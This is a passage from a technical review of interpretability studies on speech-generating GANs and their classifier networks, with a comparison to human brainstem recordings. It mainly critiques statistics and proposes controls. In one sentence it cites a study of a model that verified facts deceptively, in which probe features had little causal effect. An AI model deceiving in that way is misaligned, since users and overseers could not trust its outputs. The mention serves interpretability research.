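| Generator | Property | Last layer before the sound | Second to last | Third to last | Fourth to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGAN, syllables | vowel duration | 0.97 (adjusted R²) | – | – | – |
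| WaveGAN, syllables | intensity | 0.62 | 0.39 | – | – |
| WaveGAN, syllables | F0 | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| Deeper WaveGAN, words | F0 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ciwGAN, copying | intensity | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| ciwGAN, copying | F0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| ciwGAN, copying | F2 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| ciwGAN, copying | F1 | −0.38 | – | – | – |

Beguš and Zhou conclude that the generator produces the acoustic envelope in its earliest layers and adds faster vibrations to it in later ones, first F0 and then the formants. This sequence is the order of the layers, not the order in which the network learned these properties during training.

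This account fits the channel averages well, but much of the order follows from the architecture. The Nyquist limit keeps this speaker's F0 out of Conv1 and Conv2 and most formants out of Conv3, at least as oscillations. The envelope also has to start early. Convolutional filters are the same at every moment, so apart from edge effects they cannot set when a word begins and ends. Only the fully connected layer can do that, so its 16 time points must contain the rough position of sound and silence, which must then pass through Conv1 and all later layers to reach the output.

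The correlations also show that a layer's average activity tends to rise where the sound is louder, although the network could have represented loudness by switching between channels at the same average level. The value of 0.44 in Conv1 may understate the link, because Beguš and Zhou measured intensity only in voiced stretches and so left out the largest contrast, between sound and silence. Testing whether training produced this relation would require a comparison with an untrained generator.

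The figures are also less precise than their two decimal places imply, because the pooled values are not independent. If each of the 38 stretches in the copying experiment counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the F0 correlation is about 0.28 to 0.74 in Conv4 and 0.09 to 0.64 in Conv3. These intervals overlap too much to establish that the F0 correlation is stronger in Conv4. The decline in the intensity correlation from Conv4 to Conv1 is better supported, with intervals of 0.68 to 0.90 in Conv4 and 0.14 to 0.67 in Conv1. For the syllable network, with 25 sounds, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.77 for the F0 correlation of 0.53.

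Comparisons between the three networks are riskier still. The copying network learned from one speaker, whose pitch varied less than that of the hundreds of speakers in TIMIT, and a narrow pitch range tends to lower a correlation. But its intensity values came from several vowels and consonants in a row, which differ more in loudness than the moments within one vowel. This alone could raise its intensity correlation above the syllable network's 0.62.

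The evidence against a halved F0 in Conv2 also depends on the speaker's voice. Beguš and Zhou's plot of F0 values for the copying network runs from 250 to 325 Hz. If most of the sounds were that high, half their F0 would be 125 Hz or more, which is at or above the limit of Conv2. The layer then could not have carried the halved F0 either, so its absence there is weak evidence against halving.

### Moving one latent variable far out of range

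A correlation between a layer and the sound does not show which part of the generator's input is responsible for both. Researchers can easily investigate this by changing one of the generator's 100 latent variables, keeping the other 99 fixed and running the network again.

To find a suitable variable, Beguš generated 3,800 syllables with random latent variables and checked each by hand for an [s]. Only 271 (7%) had one. Beguš then used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on a set of numbers, to predict [s] from the 100 variables. Seven variables were especially strong predictors. When all seven were set to the end of their training range that favoured [s], either 1 or −1, 73 of 100 syllables contained an [s] or something close to it.

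A single variable could have an even stronger effect if Beguš moved it far enough beyond that range. With $z_{11}$ set to −15, 87 of 100 syllables had an [s], and at −25, 96 did.

The fully connected layer helps to explain why such large values work. In symbols, the sum of weight matrices that Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš describe is

$$H = B + z_1W_1 + z_2W_2 + \dots + z_{100}W_{100}$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights that belong to the latent variable $z_i$ and $B$ holds constants. If all weights are of similar size $w$, the contributions of the other 99 variables at any one point vary randomly with a standard deviation of

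$$w\sqrt{99/3} \approx 5.7\,w$$

since a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 has a variance of one third. At the edge of its training range, $z_{11}$ contributes only $1w$, which the rest easily drowns out. At −15 it contributes $15w$, more than two and a half times the usual variation of all the others together.

The effect then passes through the convolutional layers almost unchanged in form. Because $\text{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $a$, doubling $z_{11}$ once it outweighs everything else roughly doubles every feature map and leaves the pattern the same. Only the last layer behaves differently, because it squeezes each sample into the range from −1 to 1. This agrees with Beguš's finding that the loudness of the [s] changed little once a variable was more than about 3.5 away from zero. With $z_{11}$ at −25, the noise reached the maximum level in all 100 syllables.

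Setting a variable to an extreme value thus comes close to showing what its weights produce on their own. It is less certain that the weights play the same role during normal operation. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš point out that the weights of a random variable never reach the convolutional layers alone in training, so the sounds they produce in isolation only approximate their usual effect.

In Beguš's results, two variables, $z_{41}$ and $z_{98}$, gave a high proportion of [s] when set to 4.5 or −4.5, but the noise disappeared as they came back into the training range. Beguš suspected that their link with [s] was a side effect of something else and left them out. The seven selected variables affect the [s] inside the training range as well. Far outside it, they produced [s] sounds of different quality, with the energy of the noise distributed differently over the frequencies. These differences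 were mostly gone at the last value before the [s] disappeared. Beguš takes the extreme values to reveal the underlying function of each variable, but the differences could equally arise only because the network is operating on values that were absent from its training.

A variable may also control more than one property. *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations* (2023) studied nasal sounds in ciwGANs and found a variable that affected both nasal consonants and nasal vowels in a network trained on English-like data. Other variables interacted, so the effect of one depended on the value of another. Changing one of these variables while holding the rest at a single setting therefore shows only part of its effect.

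*Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2023) uses extreme code values to study animal calls. The researchers trained a fiwGAN on 2,209 sperm whale codas, which are short series of clicks, and raised each of its five code positions to as much as 12.5. The positions' effects were mixed together within the training range but separated at values beyond it. At those higher values, one position mainly controlled the number and regularity of the clicks, though the sounds also became noisier.

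### Following the [s] through the layers

Beguš and Zhou combined this intervention with the channel averages. They lowered $z_{11}$ from 5 to −15 in steps of 2, kept the other 99 variables fixed and recorded all four layers for each of the 11 resulting syllables. An [s] gradually appeared in the sound and grew louder.

The Conv1 average has 64 values. As $z_{11}$ fell, four of them rose into spikes and the others stayed comparatively low. Each value covers 16 milliseconds, so the four together cover 64 milliseconds, a plausible length for an [s] before another consonant. In Conv2 the spikes became a more detailed shape. In Conv3 the stretch that would become the [s] began to differ from the vowel and grew relative to it, and in Conv4 the noise, the closure and the vowel were distinct.

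Beguš and Zhou describe this as a causal relationship between the latent variable and an early form of the [s] in each layer. The intervention does show that $z_{11}$ causes the changes in both the layers and the sound, because everything else in the input was held constant. However, the spikes should grow with any variable. A dominant variable scales up every feature map in proportion, so moving a different variable to −15 should also make some values in Conv1 increase sharply. The location of the growth is more informative, since it stayed concentrated through all four layers in the part of the syllable where the [s] would appear.

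Beguš and Zhou changed only the input, so it is also unknown whether the four spikes themselves produce the [s]. Any influence of $z_{11}$ on the sound has to pass through Conv1, but some of the changes that matter for the [s] may cancel out in the average. A direct test would restore the four time points in Conv1 to their earlier values, while leaving $z_{11}$ at −15, and check whether the [s] disappears.

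### Following the copying code

In the copying network, Beguš and Zhou raised the second position of the code from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, with the first position at 0. In the series they plotted, the sound began as *dayi*, then became *daday* at about 0.6 and *tataya* at 1. In this example, raising the code added a syllable but also changed the first consonant and the end of the word. The generator never received the starting code, [0, 0], in training, because one position was always 1.

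The changes in Conv1 were less tidy than those for the [s]. A few spikes grew where the main vowel and the copied vowel would appear, but other values changed as well. In later layers, two vowels formed with a consonant between them. The silence of the closure was visible as early as Conv3, and the overall rise and fall of the word was visible in every layer.

The averages in these plots are better evidence that the network adds a syllable than that it copies one. Beguš and Zhou see the copying principle in them because the consonant looks the same on both sides of the copied vowel. But [p], [t] and [k] all have nearly silent closures, and they differ mostly in a brief burst of noise and the movement of the formants, which the early layers cannot carry as an oscillation. An average with two humps and a dip would therefore look much the same for *papali* as for *tapali*. The evidence for copying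 comes from the sounds the network generates, especially the 33 forms with a copied [s] that were not in its training data.

### Individual feature maps

Beguš and Zhou also used extreme values when they clustered the Conv4 maps into a group active mainly during the [s] and a group active throughout the syllable. They based the clusters on 1,000 generated syllables, half made with $z_{11}$ at −15 to produce an [s] and half with $z_{11}$ at 15 to prevent one.

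The division needs some caution because Beguš and Zhou fixed the number of groups at two in advance, so the procedure would have returned two groups for any data. Averaging each map over many syllables also favours the [s], which always comes at the beginning of the syllable, so its activity adds up at the same time points. Vowels start at different times in different syllables, so their activity blurs. At −15 the [s] is also much louder than in an ordinary syllable, which may be why every map in both groups had a spike at the start.

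Beguš and Zhou checked single syllables, which avoids the blurring. In a syllable without an [s], the [s] group was only weakly active compared with the other group. In a syllable with an [s], both groups were active during the noise, and the [s] group was the weaker of the two afterwards. The specialisation therefore appears in individual sounds, though they plotted only one syllable of each kind.

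Both groups of maps respond during the [s], so averaging all the maps does not hide it. But the average combines maps that are mainly active for the [s] with maps that are active throughout, so a high value could come from either group. Averaging each group separately keeps them distinct and still gives time series that a researcher can lay over the sound.

Beguš and Zhou also followed individual maps as $z_{11}$ changed. In Conv1, low values of $z_{11}$ produced a few spikes in single maps. Conv3 maps showed the outline of the noise, and Conv4 maps separated noise, silence and vowel, much as the channel averages had. For each layer, Beguš and Zhou plotted the four maps whose curves changed least by cosine distance, which compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their size. This favors maps in which $z_{11}$ strengthens or weakens an existing pattern over maps in which it replaces one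 pattern with another, such as noise with the pulses of a vowel.

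## A word classifier trained without labels

The Q-network of a ciwGAN can classify recordings of real speech, although it learned only from generated sounds. Beguš and Zhou used channel averages to find out how such a network represents different words from layer to layer.

### Eight words from two sentences

They trained a ciwGAN with eight codes on 4,052 recordings of the words "ask", "dark", "greasy", "oily", "rag", "wash", "water" and "year", and kept another 1,067 for testing. They stopped training after 121,116 steps, when the network collapsed.

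All eight words come from two sentences in TIMIT, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". The second appears in LDC's *TIMIT Sentences*. All 630 speakers read both, according to the corpus's documentation, NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*.

This balances the speakers well, since nearly all contribute one recording of each word. It also ties each word to a single context. "Year" always ends its sentence, where speakers tend to slow down. "Dark" always comes before "suit", and Beguš found [s]-like noise near the end of about 27% of a sample of 100 "dark" recordings. Any difference between two words in these data may therefore come partly from their places in the sentence.

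Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, measured how well a Q-network trained on the same words classifies the 1,067 withheld recordings. They fitted one regression that predicts the word from the Q-network's code and another that ignores the code, then compared them by AIC, a score that falls with better fit and rises with each added parameter. The AIC was 2,129.1 with the code and 4,448.2 without it.

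These scores can be turned into something easier to interpret. AIC equals $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters (56 and 7 here) and $L$ is the probability the model gives to the data. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that each regression gives to the correct word is then

$$e^{-(4448.2-14)/(2\cdot 1067)} \approx 0.125 \qquad e^{-(2129.1-112)/(2\cdot 1067)} \approx 0.39$$

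The first value is one in eight, the same as guessing. Knowing the code triples it, a gain of about 1.6 of the 3 bits needed to identify one word out of eight. The Q-network has clearly learned to distinguish the words but makes many errors.

### Level, shape and the GAMM

Averaging across the channels of Conv5, the Q-network's last convolutional layer, gives a series of 16 values for each recording. Beguš and Zhou used a generalized additive mixed model (GAMM) to test whether these series differ between words. *Generalised additive mixed models for dynamic analysis in linguistics* (Sóskuthy, 2017) explains GAMMs by starting from ordinary regression.

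A linear regression fits a straight line, $y = \alpha + \beta t$, which cannot describe a series that rises and falls. An additive model replaces $\beta t$ with a smooth curve $f(t)$, a weighted sum of simple fixed curves with weights estimated from the data. A penalty on bending stops the curve from following every random fluctuation. The fitting procedure sets the strength of this penalty automatically, for example by checking how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit.

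For recording $i$ of word $w$, the model that Beguš and Zhou describe can be written as

$$y_i(t) = \alpha + \beta_w + f(t) + d_w(t) + r_i(t) + \varepsilon_i(t)$$

The reference word, "ask", has level $\alpha$ and curve $f(t)$. For every other word, $\beta_w$ is the difference in level from "ask", and $d_w(t)$ is the difference curve, which is added to $f(t)$ to get that word's curve. The random curve $r_i(t)$ describes how one recording departs from the typical recording of its word. The remaining error is $\varepsilon_i(t)$, and the correction for autocorrelation allows part of it to carry over from one time point to the next.

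The 17,072 values in the test set come from only 1,067 recordings, so they are not independent. Beguš and Zhou's model accounts for this with the random curves and the correction. Sóskuthy simulated data in which the groups did not differ and found that models with neither safeguard produced a significant difference up to 60% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The curves $f$ and $d_w$ average zero over the series, so only $\alpha$ and $\beta_w$ affect its overall height. The level of a word is thus the mean of its series, and the shape is what remains after subtracting that mean. Some made-up series of four values show what changes each of them:

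| Series | Change from the first | Level | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 0, 0] | – | 0.5 | [−0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5] |
| [0, 0, 2, 0] | the peak comes later | 0.5 | [−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5] |
| [1, 3, 1, 1] | every value is higher by 1 | 1.5 | [−0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5] |
| [0, 4, 0, 0] | the peak is twice as high | 1 | [−1, 3, −1, −1] |
| [0, 2, 2, 0] | the peak lasts longer | 1 | [−1, 1, 1, −1] |

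A delay changes only the shape, and a constant shift changes only the level. A stronger or longer response changes both, so a difference in shape can come solely from the loudness or duration of a word.

### The eight words in Conv5

The table compares the other words with "ask", whose level in Conv5 was 0.68. The F-value measures the evidence for a difference in shape, and all seven F-values are significant at p < 0.0001.

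| Word | Level | Difference from "ask" | p for level | F for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greasy | 1.32 | 0.632 | < 0.0001 | 231.5 |
| year | 0.81 | 0.130 | < 0.0001 | 140.2 |
| oily | 0.76 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 122.4 |
| wash | 0.74 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 165.8 |
| rag | 0.66 | −0.024 | 0.43 | 110.1 |
| dark | 0.64 | −0.041 | 0.17 | 159.7 |
| water | 0.64 | −0.046 | 0.13 | 71.6 |

"Ask" differs significantly in shape from all seven other words, but in level only from "greasy", "oily" and "year". Beguš and Zhou conclude that the network gives each word a distinct shape in Conv5, which the final layer turns into a class. The regression supports this for "ask", but it does not compare the other seven words with each other. The evidence for those 21 pairs is a plot of the fitted curves.

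The result for "oily" is borderline. With seven comparisons, a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.007, which "oily" would not meet. The difference is also small compared with the variation between speakers. If each word has about 133 test recordings, the standard errors imply that recordings of one word vary in level with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the levels follow a normal distribution, a rule that used only level would distinguish "oily" from "ask" correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For "greasy", it would be correct about 90% of the time.

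A higher channel average can also mean different things in different layers. In a recording of "dark", Beguš and Zhou found that the consonant bursts raised the average in Conv5 but lowered it in Conv4.

### The fricatives of "ask" and "wash"

Whole words differ in many ways, so Beguš and Zhou also compared two single sounds, the [s] of "ask" and the [ʃ] ("sh") of "wash". They marked the sound by hand in 60 recordings of each word, took the channel averages in Conv1 to Conv4 for that interval, and rescaled them to the same duration. They left out Conv5 because it has too few time points.

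The difference in shape between the two sounds in Conv1 was no longer significant in Conv2 or in Conv4 (Conv4: F = 0.35, p = 0.56). In Conv4, the level for [ʃ] was instead 0.068 lower (t = −4.83, p < 0.00001), a large gap for a layer whose fitted curves lie roughly between 0 and 0.1. Beguš and Zhou interpret this as the network turning a difference in shape into a difference in level.

Shapes are harder to compare in the later layers, which have fewer time points. In a sample transcription by NIST, the [ʃ] of "wash" lasts 1,600 samples, or a tenth of a second. It would cover 400 time points in Conv1, 100 in Conv2, 25 in Conv3 and only about six in Conv4. The lack of points does not easily explain why the difference faded as early as Conv2, but it weakens the evidence that the two shapes are alike in Conv4.

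The neighbouring sounds are a bigger problem. With filters of 25 weights and a stride of 4, one value in layer $L$ depends on

$$1 + 24\,(1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{L-1})$$

samples of the input. For Conv1 that is 25 samples, or 1.6 milliseconds, which fits easily inside a fricative. For Conv4 it is 2,041 samples, or 128 milliseconds, longer than the whole [ʃ] in NIST's example. The Conv4 values "during" the fricative therefore also reflect what comes before and after it. In "ask" that is one vowel and a [k], and in "wash" it is another vowel and the silence that Beguš and Zhou added after the word. The difference in level may come from these surroundings as much as from the two fricatives. Splicing a [ʃ] into recordings of "ask" in place of the [s], at the same length and loudness, would separate the two explanations.

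### A network trained on all of TIMIT

Beguš and Zhou repeated the Conv5 analysis on the fiwGAN Beguš had trained on all 54,378 word recordings in TIMIT. The generator had learned some words well. Of the 70 codes Beguš tried, 29 produced mostly one recognisable word.

The test used 391 recordings of "ask", "greasy" and "wash". This time the recordings were in the training data, but only the discriminator received them, so the Q-network could not have memorised them.

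The level of "ask" was −0.095. "Greasy" was higher by 0.034 (p = 0.024), and "wash" did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). Both words differed from "ask" in shape (F = 90.3 for "greasy" and F = 22.9 for "wash"). The eight-word network showed the same pattern in both level and shape, but the two tests are not fully independent because they used the same recordings of the three words.

The levels themselves are meaningful only within one trained network. In the first network, "greasy" had almost twice the level of "ask", while in the second the gap was small and the level of "ask" was negative.

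Beguš and Zhou also plotted the difference curve between "ask" and "wash". The difference was substantial only in a narrow band of time points, which they think likely corresponds to the fricative. This is hard to establish because, by the formula above, each Conv5 value depends on 8,185 samples, or half a second of sound, which is enough to include most or all of the word. Sóskuthy also warns against relying on such plots alone. In simulations, counting any point where the confidence interval excludes zero as a difference gave false positives about 12% of the time.

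### Differences that need no training

A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that two words have the same average curve. That hypothesis was implausible from the start, because recordings of different words differ in loudness over time. A device that measured only loudness would also produce significantly different curves for "ask" and "greasy".

Duration alone could have much the same effect. Beguš and Zhou added between 4,176 and 13,203 samples of silence after each word to reach the fixed input length of 16,384. Allowing for the 25 milliseconds of silence before each word, the words lasted about 0.17 to 0.74 seconds and directly covered only about 3 to 12 of the 16 time points in Conv5. Silence has the same effect in every recording, so the channel average settles at the same resting value once a word ends. In NIST's example, "water" lasts 0.27 seconds and "year" lasts 0.42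 seconds. The average for "year" would take longer to return to that value, which would change both its level and its shape even if the network responded only to the presence of sound.

An untrained network would show how much of the difference arises in this way. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compared trained and untrained versions of three speech networks, using two common methods for measuring how well a layer represents phonemes. Most scores for the untrained versions were well above zero, and some were close to those of the trained networks. In two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, trained and untrained layers scored almost the same when phonemes were predicted from single time points, but differed clearly when each layer was pooled over the whole utterance.

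For the Q-network, the equivalent control is to pass the same 1,067 recordings through a copy with random weights. A good way to compare the two networks is to measure how accurately one can identify the word in a new recording from its Conv5 curve. This is more useful than comparing p-values, which would probably be very small for both networks. If the trained network does no better than the random one, the curves reflect the recordings and the architecture. Restricting the comparison to recordings of equal length would remove the effect of duration.

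The ciwGAN's discriminator could serve as a second control, since it has the same layer structure as the Q-network but was not trained to distinguish words. If its Conv5 averages separated the words as well as the Q-network's, this would suggest that learning to classify words contributed little to the curves.

### Information present and information used

Even a difference produced by training may not affect the network's decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes this point about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. A probe may succeed even if later layers never use the property.

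Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed the gap in a vision transformer that counts objects in images. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image and another for the whole image, and it computes its answer from the whole-image list. Huang and Chang used a method called activation patching. They ran the network on an image with two objects and then on an image with one object, copied the numbers for one patch from the first run into the second, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

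In the middle layers, copying the patch of an object shared by both images changed the network's answer from one to two, even though a probe predicted the count poorly from such patches. In the last layers, a probe predicted the count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer. These results come from only one network, trained on simple artificial images.

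Part of this cannot happen in the Q-network, because every value in its Conv5 layer feeds directly into the output, whereas the transformer's final patches can no longer affect its answer. The information the Q-network uses to identify a word must therefore pass through every layer. But the channel average may not capture that information, and it may capture other information that has no effect on the output.

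Research on image classifiers suggests caution about differences in level in particular. A unit is class-selective if it responds more strongly to one class than to others. Switching off a unit shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units, according to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). To test this need, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a highly selective unit could cut accuracy by more than 10% on particular classes, such as "bedroom" for a unit important for detecting beds. Differences in level can therefore matter for a class even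 when the network could have learned to do without them.

Some evidence about [s] comes from the Q-network's output itself, which avoids the question of whether the network uses what is being measured. Beguš and Zhou used 10,914 withheld recordings to test a fiwGAN trained on 508 words from LibriSpeech. When the Q-network set three particular code positions to 0, 47.9% of the words began with [s], compared with 5.0% when it set all three to 1. They chose the three positions using the same recordings, so the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. However, the generator gave a similar result. As they raised the three positions from 0 to 3 and held everything else constant, an initial [s] disappeared in 11 of 20 series. The Q-network evidently responds to [s] or to something that accompanies it, but these results do not show whether the channel average is involved.

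For Conv5, the trained weights can answer that question directly. The score for word $j$ is a weighted sum of all 1,024 channels $a_c$ at all 16 time points, plus a constant. If $m(t)$ is the channel average, the sum splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t,c} W_{j,c,t}\,a_c(t) = \sum_t m(t)\sum_c W_{j,c,t} + \sum_{t,c} W_{j,c,t}\,\bigl(a_c(t)-m(t)\bigr)$$

The first part comes from the average, and the second comes from the differences between channels. If the weights at a time point add up to zero, or to the same total for every word, the average at that point does not affect which word the classifier predicts, even if it clearly separates the words in a plot.

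Conv4 requires an intervention because it is followed by another layer with its own nonlinear function. One could lower all 512 channels by 0.068 during the [s] of "ask" and check whether the Q-network becomes more likely to choose the code for "wash". Comparing the result with changes of the same size in random directions would show whether the effect is specific to the average. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used such random controls on a model that verified facts truthfully or deceptively, and found that many of the features a probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour. If the uniform shift had no more effect than the random ones, the classifier would be making little use of the difference in level between [s] and [ʃ], even though that difference is real.

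## Layer averages compared with the human brain stem

An electrode on the scalp records a voltage that sums the activity of many neurons at each moment, much as the channel average is a sum over feature maps. Beguš and colleagues used this parallel to compare layers of WaveGAN with the complex auditory brainstem response (cABR), an electrical response from the early stages of hearing. The brain stem passes sound information to the cortex, and its response follows a voice closely enough to show a peak for each vibration of the vocal folds.

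Neurons that are active out of step can cancel each other's signals, as channels can. However, an electrode picks up some neurons more strongly than others, depending on their position and orientation, while the channel average weights every map equally.

### The human recordings

The brain data come from an earlier experiment in which Zhao and Kuhl (2018, *Linguistic effect on speech perception observed at the brainstem*) tested whether a listener's native language affects the cABR. They used a difference in voice onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of vocal fold vibration. Spanish speakers hear a [p] at shorter delays than English speakers do, so the same syllable can sound like "pa" to Spanish speakers and "ba" to English speakers.

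Zhao and Kuhl synthesised such a syllable from a 2-millisecond burst of noise, 10 milliseconds of silence and an [a] whose F0 fell from 95 Hz to 90 Hz. They gave listening tests to 29 monolingual English speakers and 20 native Spanish speakers, then invited back only those who relied strongly on voice onset time and whose boundary between "ba" and "pa" was on the expected side. The final sample had 14 English and 15 Spanish speakers. The Spanish speakers identified the syllable as "pa" 85% of the time and the English speakers 35% of the time.

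Each participant heard the syllable 6,000 times while watching silent videos, and Zhao and Kuhl averaged the responses. The presentations alternated between the original waveform and an inverted copy, so averaging cancels any part of the response that flips with the sound. Zhao and Kuhl kept frequencies between 80 and 2,000 Hz.

They measured two peaks, one in response to the burst and one to the start of the voice. The second peak came at 29.7 milliseconds in English speakers and 30.6 in Spanish speakers, a difference of 0.9 milliseconds (p < 0.001). The first peak did not differ in timing, and neither peak differed in height.

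Listeners with a later second peak also identified the syllable as "pa" more often (r = 0.57), but this correlation pools the two groups, which differ in both measures. Given the group means and standard deviations, the group difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.47, even if timing and perception were unrelated within each group. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the timing of the peak predicts how an individual hears the syllable.

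Beguš and colleagues describe both groups as monolingual, but the Spanish speakers in Zhao and Kuhl's study were also highly proficient in English, so they don't exactly match a network trained only on Spanish. Bilingualism alone is unlikely to have caused the later peak, though. In *Bilinguals’ speech perception in noise*, brainstem peaks came at similar times in bilinguals and monolinguals when the syllable was played in quiet, and earlier in bilinguals when it was played in noise.

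### Fitting latent variables to the syllable

Beguš and colleagues trained four WaveGANs on the first syllables of words that begin with [p], [t], [k], [b], [d] or [g]. They trained two on 9,921 English syllables from TIMIT and two on 20,359 Spanish syllables from DIMEx100, a corpus of 100 speakers, mostly from Mexico City. Each WaveGAN has a generator and a discriminator, so there were eight networks. Training lasted about 40,000 steps.

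The discriminators can receive the syllable from the experiment directly, but for the generators Beguš and colleagues had to find latent variables that produced something similar. For a target sound $s$, they searched for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert S(s) - S(G(z)) \rVert_1$$

where $S$ turns a sound into a spectrogram and the bars stand for the total absolute difference between the two spectrograms. The search starts from random latent variables and generates a sound. It then calculates how a small change in each variable would affect the difference, and adjusts all 100 variables to reduce it. The generator's weights stay fixed. If a variable leaves its permitted range, the procedure replaces it with a random value from inside the range. The fitted inputs therefore stay within normal limits, unlike the extreme values Beguš used to produce an [s].

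After 10,000 adjustments, most outputs had stopped changing. The Spanish generators produced nonsense unless the target began with silence, so Beguš and colleagues placed 1,000 zeros (about 62 milliseconds) before the syllable for all four generators. They fitted 20 outputs per generator and discarded six English ones in which they could not make out the vowel's vibrations. That left 34 English and 40 Spanish outputs, 74 in total.

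They then analysed the layer closest to the sound in each network, which is Conv4 in the generator and Conv1 in the discriminator. They consider the generator a model of speaking and the discriminator a model of listening, so the discriminator is the closer match to the human experiment, in which people only listened.

### How similar the signals are

When the discriminators received the original syllable, the channel average in Conv1 peaked at the burst and at each vibration of the vowel, as the cABR does. Beguš and colleagues averaged the two networks for each language and compared the result with the average response of that language's speakers. The correlation was 0.74 for English and 0.77 for Spanish. Over a 20-millisecond stretch with two vibrations, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.82, respectively.

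Beguš and colleagues stress that the signals are this similar "without any transformations". They fitted no weights, whereas earlier comparisons usually fitted a regression that weights a network's units to predict the brain response as well as possible. Avoiding the regression is an advantage, because a regression with many weights can create a resemblance that the layer doesn't have by itself.

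However, they did process the signals before calculating the correlations. They aligned them at the burst, multiplied the network's series by 33.3 or 50, lowered it so that silence was at zero, and resampled it to match the brain recording. These steps have little effect on a Pearson correlation. They also applied dynamic time warping, which can have a large effect because it stretches and compresses two series locally to match as closely as possible. For example, the series [0, 1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 0] have a correlation of −0.33, but warping can repeat a zero at the start of the first and at the end of the second. Both then become [0, 0, 1, 0, 0], with a correlation of 1.

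The reported correlations therefore show that the two signals have similar shapes once most timing differences are removed. They give little information about how well the signals match in time, which is what differed between English and Spanish speakers.

Any system that follows the syllable should also show some similarity to the brain stem response. The vowel has a pulse about every 11 milliseconds, so even a simple measure of the sound's local energy would have peaks at that interval. The two signals also have similar upper frequency limits, for unrelated reasons. Zhao and Kuhl's filter removed everything above 2,000 Hz from the brain recordings, and 2,000 Hz is also the Nyquist limit of Conv1. Beguš and colleagues, however, take the presence of F0 and the lower formants in both signals as evidence of similar processing.

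Testing an untrained discriminator would show how much of the correlation comes from training. Beguš and colleagues object to correlations in earlier work because untrained models can produce them too. Comparing each network with speakers of the other language would also be useful. If the English networks matched the Spanish listeners just as well, the correlations would reflect the syllable rather than the language.

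### The delay of each peak

Beguš and colleagues measured timing separately, without warping. For each vibration $n$ of the vowel, they found the peak in the sound and the peak in the channel average and calculated the peak delay

$$\Delta t_n = t_{n,\text{sound}} - t_{n,\text{layer}}$$

A negative value means the layer peaks later than the sound. The researchers took the absolute value of the sound first, so a deep trough counts as a peak.

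A delay means something different in a network than in the brain. The first strong vibration of the voice comes 19 milliseconds into Zhao and Kuhl's syllable, so the brain's second peak follows it by about 11 milliseconds, mostly because signals take time to travel through the ear and nerves. A convolutional layer has no travel time, and each value in Conv1 depends on just 1.6 milliseconds of sound. A late peak there means only that the filters respond most strongly to a slightly earlier part of that stretch. In the generator, a peak in Conv4 can fall later on the time axis than the peak in the sound it helps to produce.

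With the original syllable as input, the first vowel peak in Conv1 came about 0.5 milliseconds earlier in the English-trained discriminators than in the Spanish-trained ones, the same direction as in the brain. The English peaks were also earlier in vibrations 2, 4, 6 and 7. Beguš and colleagues could not test these differences statistically because they had only one measurement per network.

They therefore also analysed the 74 fitted outputs, using a regression with language, vibration and training run as predictors. The table gives the English delay minus the Spanish delay in milliseconds. Positive values mean that the Spanish-trained networks peaked later, as Spanish speakers did.

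| Vibration | Generator, Conv4 | p | Discriminator, Conv1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burst | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.012 | −0.3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.3 | < 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.16 | −0.8 | < 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.035 | −0.1 | 0.76 |

The differences for vibrations 8 to 11 are not significant. In the generator, the differences for vibrations 2, 4, 5 and 7 are significant, but only those for 4 and 5 remain so after correction for multiple comparisons. In the discriminator, the differences for vibrations 3 and 6 remain significant after correction, and the difference for vibration 6 is in the opposite direction to the brain's.

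The pattern matches the human data poorly. In the brain, the two groups differ in their response to the start of the voice, which corresponds to vibration 1, and their later peaks align almost perfectly. In the networks, the difference is not significant at vibration 1 but is significant at several later vibrations. Beguš and colleagues suggest that the first vibration is weaker in the networks, so noise affects it more. This could explain the missing difference at vibration 1, but not the later differences.

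Beguš and colleagues also point out that the effects are similar in size, at 0.9 milliseconds in the brain and 0.5 to 1.3 in the networks. This similarity is less informative than it seems, because both significance and filter length restrict the differences that can be reported. The standard error for most vibrations in the generator is about 0.3 milliseconds, so a difference has to reach roughly 0.6 to be significant. The filter is 1.6 milliseconds long, which limits how far a peak in Conv1 can move.

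### Why the direction can change

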